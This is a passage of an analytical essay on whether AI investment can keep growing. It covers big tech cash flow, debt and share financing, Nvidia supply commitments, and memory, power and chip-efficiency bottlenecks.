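For now, these companies can't cover that growth from AI revenue. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли \$900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (what is left after running costs and investments) of minus \$45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from \$36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's was still positive, at \$18.6 billion. Demand also appears strong, since Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to \$30.7 billion,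 according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

We can make a simple estimate of how much AI would have to earn by assuming that data-centre equipment lasts five years and that its owner reinvests all earnings after running costs.

| Yearly growth in investment | Yearly earnings needed per \$100 of equipment |
|---|---|
| 15% | \$30 |
| 57% | \$64 |
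| 84% | \$88 |

At the current growth rate of 84%, equipment would have to earn back most of its price every year. The middle row shows roughly the requirement for 2027 if investment reaches \$1,163 billion, the upper end of a Bank of America estimate that LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. Bank of America expects spending on that scale to leave cash flow at about negative \$163 billion.

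Until AI earns that much, the money has to come from advertising, online shopping, lenders and shareholders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued \$218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Meta plans to sell up to \$95 billion of new shares, and Finance.ua says chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting the sale. When suppliers help finance their customers, high chip sales are weaker evidence that the final users of AI are paying enough.

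Outside money can keep the loop going for years, and investors who expect an explosion may be willing to wait. But they can also change their minds quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off of technology shares as investors came to doubt that the spending would bring fast returns. If investors cut back their spending, compute would grow more slowly even if research were going well.

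### Chips, memory and power

More money buys more compute only if suppliers can deliver it. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of \$107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year before. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so only about a quarter of what customers paid covered production costs. Growth in investment can overstate growth in compute because, when chips are scarce, part of any extra spending raises the seller's profits without adding computing power.

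Nvidia's orders show how far ahead the industry has to plan. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from \$119 billion to \$390 billion within six months. It expects delivery of \$69 billion of this by late January 2027, \$203 billion in the following financial year, and the remaining \$118 billion or so later. A sudden improvement in AI could raise demand for chips within weeks, but the factories would still be filling orders placed a year or more earlier.

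Most of the latest increase came from multi-year memory contracts. RL and inference are the workloads that depend most on memory, so a memory shortage could limit how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, even if it has enough arithmetic capacity for training.

Installing new chips seems to have become faster. Tom's Hardware reports that large customers brought systems with Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. That shortens one part of the chip-technology loop, but not the slower work of making the chips.

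Buildings and electricity can also be bottlenecks. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by \$5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, and The Business Times reports that shortages of both advanced chips and power have persisted across the industry. In the short run these inputs are close to perfect complements, since a data centre can do no computing without both chips and power.

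Over a few years, more efficient chips can partly make up for scarce electricity. Suppose total computing capacity is to keep growing 3.3-fold a year. If the work chips do per unit of energy grows 1.4-fold a year, the electricity supply has to grow about 2.4-fold a year. If the supply can grow only 1.5-fold, chips have to become 2.2 times as efficient every year, and owners would have to replace older chips quickly to get the benefit.
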